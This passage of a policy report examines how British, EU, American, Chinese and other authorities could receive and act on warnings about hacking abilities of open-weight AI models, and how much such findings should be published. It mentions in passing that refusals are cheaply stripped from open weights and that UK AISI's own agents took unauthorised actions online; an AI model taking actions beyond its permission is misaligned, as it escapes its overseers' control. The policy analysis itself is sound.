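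UK AISI and the NCSC are both part of the government, so AISI should be able to pass a test result to the NCSC without much formality. The two are also working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

In November, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. For open-weight models, the lack of any power to act matters more than the lack of guaranteed access. The committee lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of power to restrict or halt deployment and weak safeguards for "irreversible release", a term that fits the publication of weights.

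Under regulations from 2018, British sector regulators such as Ofgem, which oversees energy, can demand information from operators of essential services, inspect them, order them to fix poor security and fine them up to £17 million. If UK AISI found that a model could attack a controller used in power stations, the NCSC could warn the operators, but only the regulator could compel them to act. The regulator would first have to show that a company was failing in its general duty to manage risk, so forcing it to install a patch would be slow.

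### Would Britain make testing compulsory?

In August, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that the government had not ruled out compulsory testing before release. This was based on a statement to Parliament on 8 July, in which the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. Narayan also noted that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI already gave UK AISI early access to their recent leading models. This access offers little direct help with the models that attackers can download.

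The minister sounded firmer in the autumn. In a speech on 12 October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and acknowledged that openly distributed models cross borders (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). Narayan told the Commons the same day that the government could not rely solely on developers to judge their own risks (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The main measures, however, were to strengthen the government's cyber defences, have a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents, and look at what an existing cybersecurity bill could do.

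On 6 December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law requiring independent tests, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that most frontier AI comes from the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to the technology if it legislated alone.

Some evidence supports this worry. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. But the worry applies mainly to hosted models. A developer cannot keep published weights out of Britain, so British users would be unlikely to lose them. For the same reason, a developer with no British business could ignore the law.

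Another argument for leaving things as they are is that UK AISI depends on developers' goodwill. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes its position as delicate while calls for regulation grow. Companies might be less open with an institute that could punish them. Parliament could avoid this by giving the powers to a separate regulator and leaving UK AISI to supply the evidence.

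Some members of the House of Lords want emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, September 2026). These powers could stop a British data centre from hosting a dangerous open-weight model, but they would not affect an attacker who runs the model abroad.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

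New British powers are most likely to come from the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was close to becoming law at the start of December. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take up the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The Bill extends the 2018 regulations to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. It also tightens the rules on reporting incidents and requires reports to be copied to the NCSC.

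The Bill, as introduced in 2025, would let a minister order a regulated organisation to act against a threat to national security. This is the most useful part of the Bill for responding to a capability warning. The government's examples of such action included closer monitoring and isolating a high-risk system. A well-supported warning about an open-weight model could probably justify an order before any attack took place.

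The order would reach only regulated organisations, though, and many of the small, weakly defended networks that these models can already break into are unregulated. A Lords committee also thought the Bill too narrow. *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that the committee urged ministers to widen the scope of cyber regulation and give regulators enough resources to enforce it.

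#### The clause on AI

On 19 October the UK government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Ministers would settle the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry. Smith, who objects to how little time Parliament had to examine the clause, reads it much more broadly, as allowing the government to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products, make developers run tests and penalise those that refuse.

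Both descriptions could be right, because ministers can use a broad power narrowly. This may also explain how Reynolds could oppose compulsory testing while the Bill was in its final stages, since a power to demand a test in particular cases is different from a rule that every frontier model must pass one.

The clause is poorly suited to warnings about misuse. According to Smith, it could cover a model because an essential service relies on it. If an energy company uses a product built on an open-weight model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. Suppose testers find that GLM-5.3 can break into energy companies' systems. The clause might apply if British energy companies run the model themselves, but not merely because criminals run it. If GLM-5.3 is popular, it may well have both kinds of user, which would give ministers a reason to demand its test results from Z.AI.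 They would have trouble punishing the company if it refused, because it is Chinese.

Ministers could more easily tell the energy company to stop using the model. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in August the government also floated a ban on essential services buying from risky vendors. Either step would have the same limits as an American ban on using a Chinese model.

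### The EU's route from an alert to a recall

Under the EU's AI Act, a warning about one model can lead to an order taking it off the market. The European Commission runs the process through its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission can enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

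The process has five steps.

1. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, sends the AI Office a "qualified alert". The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert has to set out the facts and name a contact at the developer.
2. The AI Office informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then require documents from the developer, including its test results. The office may start with an informal discussion.
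3. If the documents are not enough, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand technical access, including to source code.
4. The Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer may offer its own safety measures instead, and the Commission can make these binding.
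5. A developer that refuses to cooperate at any of these stages risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act uses the word "request" for the measures in step 4, but a request backed by a fine is an order in practice.

An outside researcher cannot send a qualified alert, and would have to give the panel a report that its experts can check and persuade it to send one.

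#### Which open-weight models the Act covers

The Act excuses developers of open-source models from some paperwork, but the exemption ends if the model has systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A common estimate of the total is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

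Many large open-weight models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Training a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token on 28 trillion tokens takes about 6.7 × 10^24 operations, which is two thirds of the threshold. Such a model could be very good at hacking and still not fall under the presumption.

The panel can alert the AI Office that the model should have systemic-risk status anyway. The Commission can then designate it on other grounds, such as benchmark results or the number of business users. Needing an extra decision is a drawback when people are already downloading the model.

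Modified copies are harder to deal with under the EU AI Act. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 generally treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who publishes a copy without them would usually have none of a provider's duties.

A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative there before offering a model with systemic risk, even if the weights are open. This gives the AI Office someone to contact, but the office may still struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese company that earns little in Europe.

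#### What a recall can achieve

The Act defines recall and withdrawal for AI systems, meaning finished products. Recall means getting a product back from users or disabling it, and withdrawal means stopping further supply. A developer that has published weights can partly withdraw them by deleting its own uploads, but it cannot recall them.

The order also applies only to the EU market. A developer might comply by blocking European visitors from its download page, but people in Europe could still get the model by using a VPN or finding another copy on an American or Chinese site.

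An order would have more effect on businesses. European companies would have a strong reason to stop building the model into their products, and European cloud companies would probably stop offering it. A fine could also make the developer more careful about its next release.

The Commission has its best opportunity when a developer offers a hosted model before publishing the weights. The hosted version may already be on the EU market, so the AI Office could act while the weights are still private. A gap of about two weeks, as with GLM-5.3, is probably too short for all five steps unless the panel already has test results when the hosted version appears. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to finish.

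### What CSIRTs and ENISA add

National cybersecurity authorities, not the AI Office, can order a hospital or a power company to act. Their powers come from an EU directive known as NIS2. Each member state also has at least one CSIRT, the EU's usual name for a CERT. CSIRTs send warnings and coordinate the disclosure of software flaws. They may also scan publicly accessible systems for weaknesses, so a CSIRT that learned which product a model can attack could look for exposed copies.

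ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the national teams and runs shared services such as a vulnerability database. In September it opened a platform where manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, according to Business Quarter's *EU cyber reporting rules enter force* (2026). A laboratory finding about a model would not trigger that duty. ENISA cannot give orders to operators.

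Under NIS2, national authorities can give essential operators binding instructions, including measures needed to prevent an incident, and set a deadline. In some countries, including Germany, one agency both runs the CSIRT and supervises operators, so the people who receive a warning work alongside those who can order operators to act on it. Other countries separate the two jobs. Many member states were late in passing the national laws that NIS2 requires, so the power may be better established in some countries than in others.

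The AI Act's procedure for qualified alerts includes no step for informing CSIRTs, so an alert could spend weeks with AI regulators without reaching network operators. Anyone in Europe with a cyber finding should send it to a national CSIRT as well as to the AI Office.

### Who could receive a warning in China

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so a Chinese recipient of a warning could sometimes do more than any Western one. A developer can hold back weights it has not yet published. Chinese officials can also put pressure on Chinese hosting sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, where copies might remain after an American site removed a model.

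The developer is the best party to warn before a model is released, but can do much less afterwards. Z.AI's delay of GLM-5.3 suggests that the company takes findings of dangerous capabilities seriously. A public report can also reach a developer in time, as the joint assessment of Kimi K3 did, although its results were not alarming enough to give Moonshot AI much reason to wait.

CNCERT, China's national response team, is the most obvious official recipient for a cyber warning. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China and belongs to FIRST, the worldwide association of such teams, so foreign CERTs know how to reach it. It also led work on the 2025 edition of China's AI safety governance framework, so it should have staff who understand a finding about a model's capabilities. But CNCERT mainly coordinates and advises, and another body would have to give any order.

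The Cyberspace Administration could give one. Rules from 2023 let regulators make a company correct or suspend a generative AI service offered to the public in China. The rules do not clearly cover weights published for people abroad, but few Chinese developers would refuse an informal request from their regulator. The commerce ministry could also restrict exports of the technology. CFG notes doubts about whether Beijing will keep accepting open releases if it comes to see them as a threat to its strategic interests.

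#### The risk of sending software flaws

In China, reports of software flaws usually go to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Rules from 2021 require companies to report flaws in their products to the ministry within two days, and forbid people to share unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese researcher who saw a model find an unpublished flaw in American software could therefore tell the American company, but not CISA or UK AISI.

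Western senders have the opposite worry, because the ministry reportedly shares flaws with bodies connected to Chinese intelligence, which could use them before a patch is available. A sensible Western tester would tell the Chinese recipient what the model can do but withhold the working attack code.

#### Is there a working channel?

Chinese bodies appear to have no standing channel for sharing urgent findings with CAISI or UK AISI. UK AISI has announced partnerships or joint work with the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Australia, but none with a Chinese institute. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. China has a counterpart to the Western institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of universities and research bodies with no regulatory powers.

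Distrust is another obstacle. CNCERT has publicly accused the United States of hacking Chinese organisations. CAISI's job includes searching "adversary" systems for backdoors and foreign influence, so a Chinese official could easily take its warning for an attempt to damage a competitor. Chinese officials might take a warning more seriously if it came from a university, with tests that Chinese researchers can repeat. They have a reason to listen, since criminals can use a Chinese model against Chinese networks too.

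### The international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government testing bodies. It began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. It took its present name in December 2025.

The network's public work is about evaluation methods. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue outlining best practice, according to UK AISI. An earlier joint exercise tested AI agents on fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. Shared methods help with warnings indirectly, because a Korean official can rely more readily on a British result if both countries test in similar ways. But the network has not publicly described any system for sending urgent findings to its members.

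Countries are more likely to share urgent findings bilaterally. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share access to them, and their joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows they can do so within days. UK AISI's agreement with its Australian counterpart, announced in May 2026, also covers sharing research findings.

The British Bill could make wider sharing harder. Telecompaper reports that it would limit international information-sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That would leave out Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore, four of the network's founding members. The limit probably applies to information that regulators collect under the Bill, so UK AISI might still be able to send those four countries its own test results.

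#### South Korea and Singapore

South Korea's science ministry can investigate suspected violations of the country's AI Basic Act and order developers to stop or correct them. The Act, in force since January 2026, puts safety duties on developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. A foreign developer needs a Korean representative only if it has substantial business in the country, which a company that just publishes weights may not have.

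Singapore's strongest powers are over those who defend computer systems. CFG describes Singapore's AI safety institute as more concerned with particular applications than with frontier models. But under the Cybersecurity Act of 2018, the government can give directions to owners of critical computer systems. In an emergency, a minister can direct any person or organisation to take measures against a serious and imminent threat to essential services. Officials would have to decide whether a public model that can attack those services is an imminent threat before anyone has used it to do so. If they decided it was, Singapore could order operators to act within hours, without controlling the model.

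### The powers compared

The table includes the American agencies for comparison. Directing defenders means ordering a network operator to act, which is more than advising it.

| Body | Can it demand information? | Can it restrict a model? | Can it direct defenders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | No | No | No |
| CISA | Only the identity of owners of vulnerable devices | Only on civilian federal systems | Civilian federal agencies only |
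| US Commerce Department | Some, under export rules | Probably before publication; little effect afterwards | No |
| UK AISI | No | No | No |
| NCSC | No | No | No |
| British regulators and ministers | From essential services; perhaps from AI developers under the Bill | Not at present | Regulators can enforce security duties; the Bill would let ministers give national-security directions |
| European Commission, through the AI Office | Yes, from model developers | Yes, on the EU market | No |
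| National cyber authorities in the EU | Yes, from regulated operators | No | Yes, where national law gives effect to NIS2 |
| ENISA | No | No | No |
| CNCERT | No clear power | No | Mainly advises |
| Chinese regulators | Yes, from companies in China | Yes for services in China; probably also a planned release of weights | Yes, in China |
| South Korea's science ministry | Yes, when investigating a violation | Can order a developer to stop or correct a violation | Not under the AI Basic Act |
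| Singapore's government | Yes, when investigating a cyber threat | No specific power | Yes |

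## Deciding who is told: public reports, restricted notices and secrecy

Once testers have confirmed a finding, officials have to decide who may read it. If they publish the details, every hospital and water company can prepare, but criminals also learn which model to download and what to use it for. If they keep the finding secret, they avoid informing criminals but leave most defenders unwarned. They also have several options in between, such as restricted notices.

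### What a warning can give away

In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. Three of the kinds he listed apply to capability warnings. A data hazard comes from directly usable details, such as working attack code. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as the news that a model can compromise a whole network unaided, which may prompt people to try it. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public, such as when a testing body names one dangerous model among the many on Hugging Face.

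A well-known example of an attention hazard comes from a 1999 memo later found on a computer in Kabul. In it, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who went on to lead al-Qaeda, wrote that he and his colleagues had noticed biological weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy the weapons were to make.

CAISI took a small risk of this kind in July. Its public summary on GLM-5.2 says the model's safeguards block fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models CAISI compared it with, which could attract people who want to misuse it. Publishing the finding was still probably right. The summary also notes that anyone running an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, so an expert gains almost nothing from the finding, and a beginner could have discovered it by asking the model a few questions.

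### Why secrets about public weights do not last

A developer can keep a finding about a hosted model fairly private because outsiders can test only the filtered service, but anyone with enough hardware can test public weights. Irregular ran its own copy of GLM-5.2 and published the results, and Barry ranks open-weight models by cyber ability for Epoch AI. Criminals can run similar tests without disclosing what they find.

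Suppose ten outside groups are testing a new model, and each has a 5% chance per week of publishing the same finding. If they work independently, the chance that the finding is still secret after four weeks is 0.95^40, or about 13%. Secrecy therefore helps only if the few defenders who know about it can finish their work within those weeks.

Some findings stay secret for longer. If an institute spent a month training a copy of the model to bring out a hidden ability, other groups may not discover that ability soon, so the training method deserves more protection than an ordinary benchmark score. An attacker can quickly test a model's code, but someone with a model's instructions for biology laboratory work may need months to find out whether they work. An official statement that the instructions are sound would save that person a lot of time.

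A public report can also leave out the model's name, but this offers little protection when the weights are open. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, released safety results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.AI). ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the institute rated nine of them medium risk and that most of its reported results are anonymous. A company using one of the 15 could not tell whether its model was one of the nine, while a determined attacker could download the likely candidates and try them.

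### From a public summary to a classified assessment

A public summary without methods is the most open realistic option. It names the model and gives the scores, but leaves out the prompts, the attack code and any special training. Every defender can read it, including those abroad. However, a small utility may not know the summary exists. It also may not know how to respond, because no one can work out from a benchmark score which machine to fix.

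Officials can send more detail in a restricted notice. Most CERTs mark these notices with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels for how widely recipients may share the information. FIRST, the association of CERTs, maintains the protocol, and the current version dates from 2022.

| Marking | Who may see it | What a capability warning might contain |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | The method that brought out the ability |
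| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | An industrial controller that the model can attack, before a fix exists |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need to know | The same details, sent to a company that runs other organisations' computers |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | Signs of an attack that hospital security teams should look for |
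| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The model's name, its scores and general advice |

The difference between the two AMBER levels matters to small organisations. A rural clinic rarely has security staff, but it may pay a contractor to look after its network. The contractor can pass on a warning marked AMBER to the clinic, but not one marked AMBER+STRICT.

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a convention, and its labels do not make a document classified. Someone who ignores a label mainly risks not being sent later notices. A publicly owned utility may also have to release a notice under its state's open-records law unless an exemption applies. The more people receive a notice, the more likely it is to leak, so officials should assume that a TLP:GREEN notice sent to thousands of hospitals will become public.

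For more sensitive findings, officials can brief people who hold security clearances. This works for large banks, power companies and telecoms operators, which often have a few cleared employees. It misses nearly all of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States, most of which serve small towns. Agencies can sometimes clear people for a single meeting, as they did for state election officials in February 2018. But even a cleared engineer may be unable to tell colleagues why the work is urgent.

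A classified assessment stays within government unless somebody decides to share it. It suits the military and intelligence agencies, which can act on it without telling anyone else. According to the Office of Senator Budd, EO 14409 lets the NSA director decide when to share the government's assessments with developers and researchers. The order also gives selected "trusted partners" early access to powerful models, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that there are no public criteria for choosing them, so a water company cannot tell whether it would qualify. The number of partners may be small. In June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for roughly 100 vetted American organisations, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*.

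The Federation also objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. It suggests having federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have staff with security clearances and secure buildings, and they don't depend on developers for money. An outside check would help catch mistakes but add some delay, and it would not tell any more defenders about a threat. The Federation's other proposal, that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, could get warnings to more defenders if the criteria allowed the contractors that look after small utilities to qualify.

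### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISSI to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's summary of the article, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The pause was to last while the government implemented EO 14409, which President Trump had signed a week earlier. Concern was growing at the time that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISSI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

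The administration does not appear to have published the instruction or a detailed justification for it. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Some officials complained privately that the instruction gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 26 June. He supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISSI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's earlier reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. This is a good argument for publishing flaws that endanger a model's own users, but it doesn't settle whether to publish how well a model can attack other people.

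#### Did the government lift the pause?

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, within seven weeks of the Journal's article. NIST updated the Kimi K3 page in August, and CAISI published its report on GLM-5.3 in September.

In November an Associated Press article, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), overstated the change when it described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. Besides the three assessments, Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark it had made with the centre, as FedScoop reported in October, and NIST released CAISI's draft on measuring uplift on 24 November.

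There is no known announcement that the pause ended. Most likely, either it never applied in practice to Chinese open-weight models, or officials approved those reports one by one. All three assessments were of such models. The first two came out before the White House finished its testing framework in August, so the framework's completion cannot explain their release. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration also told the centre to publish, where appropriate, evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

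Even so, the centre may have become less open about that last subject. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited a report that the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. He asked why officials had blocked the centre's reports and requested an answer by 1 September.

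If there is an exception for Chinese models, the pause has limited warnings about open-weight models less than the headlines suggest, because most of the strongest ones are Chinese. The centre's reports since 2025 had mostly been about Chinese models, and the joint assessment even included scores for American models as a comparison. But the exception would depend on who made the model rather than on how dangerous the information is. CAISI might be unable to publish a warning that Beam, an American model, could break into small companies' networks, even though it could publish the same warning about GLM-5.3 and attackers can download either model.

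#### Who controls the centre's findings

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that officials could now alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and the centre is in a weak position to resist pressure because it has no permanent director and the head of NIST is filling in.

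There are other signs of a preference for secrecy. In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a web page section about its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In August, five Democratic senators complained in a letter about opaque standards for judging a model's national security risk (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The administration later declined to release key documents about the testing framework, despite an agreement in September with a non-profit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

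There are good reasons to hide the test questions, but hiding the rules on who gets tested and who sees the results is much harder to justify. An attacker would learn very little from those rules, and defenders need them to know whether to expect a warning.

### What UK AISI publishes

UK AISI publishes a good deal but holds back the parts that would help an attacker most. In early 2024 it announced that it would release only some of its results, keep its detailed methods confidential, and withhold commercially or nationally sensitive material. That May it published results for five models under colour names such as "Red" and "Purple".

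UK AISI now often names the models. Its July study of open weights gives scores, token limits and costs, enough for a security manager to judge how cheap an attack has become. Many of the institute's tasks are private, so readers cannot use them to practise attacks. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) describes the institute's part in work on reproducible benchmark results. Keeping tasks private is somewhat at odds with that work, because outsiders cannot fully repeat a test they are not allowed to see.

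UK AISI also meant the July study as a warning, and urged organisations with access to the most capable closed systems to act before similar abilities became available without the same safeguards. The study gave defenders advice they could act on, and revealed little that attackers could not have learned by trying the models.

UK AISI also disclosed that its own agents had taken unauthorised actions online, which suggests a commitment to openness. But no law guarantees that openness, and ministers could presumably give the institute the same instruction that CAISI received.

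### Which findings to publish

Supporters of secrecy can argue that wrongly publishing a finding is harder to correct than wrongly withholding it, because officials can release a secret finding later but cannot withdraw a published one. Attackers also need to learn about only one useful model, whereas a warning helps defenders only if thousands of them read it and act, which many small organisations won't do. Publishing the details of a flaw with no fix, or of a biological method that a laboratory cannot easily defend against, could therefore help attackers at once and defenders hardly at all.

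One argument for publishing warnings is that there are too many defenders to warn privately. No government can give security clearance to everyone who runs a hospital network, and it often doesn't know who they are. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes in the tests, and makes it harder for officials to hide a result that embarrasses a favoured company.

Public reports can also correct false alarms. The headline of SecureWorld's article *Alert* said that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* concluded that the public results did not show that the model matched Mythos at building attacks. CAISI's tests support eWeek's conclusion, because GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which measures that skill. A defender who read only the SecureWorld headline could have spent money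 on the wrong threat.

The case for openness is stronger for most cyber findings about public weights. A testing body should normally publish the model's name, its scores, the cost of an attack and some general advice within days, whichever country the model comes from. Attackers can find out most of this themselves, and the advice also helps defend against other models.

Three kinds of findings need more care. If a test exposed an unpatched flaw, the public should get the details only once there is a fix. Methods for making a model more dangerous should go only to other testers, under TLP:RED or in classified form. Biological findings should be restricted at first, because official confirmation could itself help an attacker and few defenders need the details.

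A finding may also depend on intelligence, for example if the NSA learns from an intercepted message that a foreign government is using the model against power companies. The source has to stay secret, but the advice can still be shared. Intelligence agencies already write some reports with a "tear line", below which the text is safe to pass on to people with lower clearances or none. Operators could then learn which controller to disconnect without learning how the government knew. Some would ignore the advice, since disconnecting equipment is expensive and they would have only the government's word for the danger. If the model's weights are public, CAISI could help by publishing an ordinary test result that shows the same ability.

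## How CISA and national CERTs alert defenders

Once officials have decided what they can release, it has to reach the people who protect the computers at hospitals, banks and water companies. CISA and the national CERTs already alert these people to ordinary cyber threats. Their channels work best when an agency can identify a particular flaw or attack. Several of the American channels have lost funding or staff since early 2025.

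### The channels

The most visible channel is the public alert, which anyone can read online or receive by email. The agency describes how attackers work, recommends steps to take, and often adds indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses or file names that defenders can search for. Several agencies can also sign the same text as a joint advisory, but they usually need days or weeks to agree on the wording, especially when they are in different countries.

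CISA and the NCSC also contact organisations directly. CISA scans the internet-facing systems of organisations that enrol and sends them weekly reports. The NCSC's free Early Warning service notifies organisations of suspicious activity at internet addresses they have registered. When a security company tells CISA that ransomware criminals have entered a network, CISA's field staff phone the victim, ideally before the criminals lock any files. CISA issued more than 2,000 of these warnings in 2024. The employee who had largely run the programme reportedly left in December 2025, and it is unclear how many calls the agency still makes.

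CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing service, which began in 2016, sends indicators such as addresses and file fingerprints to participants' security software within minutes, without anyone having to write an alert. The number of indicators shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, well before the recent cuts, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2024. The service depends on Congress keeping the 2015 information-sharing act in force, because that law gives participants their legal protection.

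Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) are membership bodies for particular sectors. Their staff collect members' reports, remove identifying details and send out warnings suited to the sector's equipment, often on the same day. Charges on electricity users fund the electricity ISAC, and banks pay for theirs. The Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments, relied heavily on CISA until the agency stopped funding it on 30 September 2025. It then turned to membership fees, which small towns are least able to pay. CISA said it would instead support local governments with grants, free tools and its own advisers.

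The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan also called for a new ISAC for AI, though it is unclear whether one has begun work. Meserole advised Congress to help existing ISACs handle information about advanced models, since building on trusted relationships is quicker than creating new institutions. This advice seems right for operators, who are unlikely to join a second centre just to hear about AI.

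CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), set up in 2021, brings together large technology, security and telecoms companies that can protect many customers at once. Members and officials share unpublished findings in private chat channels, sometimes within hours. CISA's January 2025 playbook on AI incidents drew on two of the collaborative's exercises, which involved about 150 specialists. The playbook gives companies a checklist of what to send and explains how CISA will check the information and pass it on. A developer could use the same contacts to report that a model is good at hacking, although the checklist is not designed for reporting test scores. The collaborative reportedly lost many of its contractors in mid-2025, when a support contract lapsed.

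### Why a capability warning does not fit

All these channels work well for sharing a numbered software flaw, a malicious file or an address that attackers use, and security software can often act on such details automatically. A warning about a model's capabilities may contain none of them. CAISI's September finding on GLM-5.3, for example, included no file for a hospital to search for and no address to block. Blocking Hugging Face would not help either, because attackers run the model on their own machines and the hospital sees only the resulting traffic.

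An analyst at the CERT therefore has to work out what operators should do differently because the model exists. This takes judgement and an understanding of both the test and the operators' equipment. It allows an earlier warning, because a test result can reach defenders before the first attack, whereas an indicator exists only after an attacker has done something.

### The warnings of 2026

The heads of six agencies, two of them American, signed the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) on 22 June. They told boards and executives that AI would transform attack and defence within months. They urged organisations to expose fewer systems, patch faster, deal with unsupported equipment, tighten access and practise responding to break-ins, and to use AI in their own defences. They acknowledged that none of these actions was new. They named no model and gave no test result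 or patching deadline. Two days later the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) repeated the call to organisations in Canada.

The signatories did not mention open weights, but Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read the statement as accepting that governments could no longer keep these abilities from criminals. Uren described a hacker of modest skill who had used two older closed models to break into at least 14 companies, and thought the hacker could now do the same with an open model on his own computer. Uren concluded that governments should put more effort into tightening security and less into safeguards and export bans.

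In August the NSA, the FBI and other federal agencies issued a much more specific advisory about Siemens S7 controllers, small industrial computers that run pumps and other machinery. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* reports that attackers used internet scanning services to find exposed controllers, attacked them with scripts that AI had helped write, and disguised their malware as a monitoring tool. The targets were in energy, water and agriculture. The agencies told operators to isolate the controllers from the internet and install updates as soon as they were available. TechRadar names no AI model, but a water company would not need to know which one the attackers used, since the advice would be the same.

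Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably. This changed in the autumn, when attackers began using agentic offensive frameworks, programs that connect a language model to hacking tools and let it carry out several stages of an attack with little human help. The best known is ARTEX, an open-source program for security testing released in July.

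The NCSC warned about these frameworks on 24 November in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, and dated a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC named ARTEX and five other frameworks, and partly blamed "cheap, capable open models". This is the clearest official link so far between real attacks and open weights, although Martin names no model. The NCSC told organisations to get the basics right, because attackers were using familiar weaknesses such as forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces. It thought good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

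If so, many organisations had not followed the advice of 22 June. They had about three months before attacks began to rise, enough time to disconnect a forgotten server but probably not to replace an old control system.

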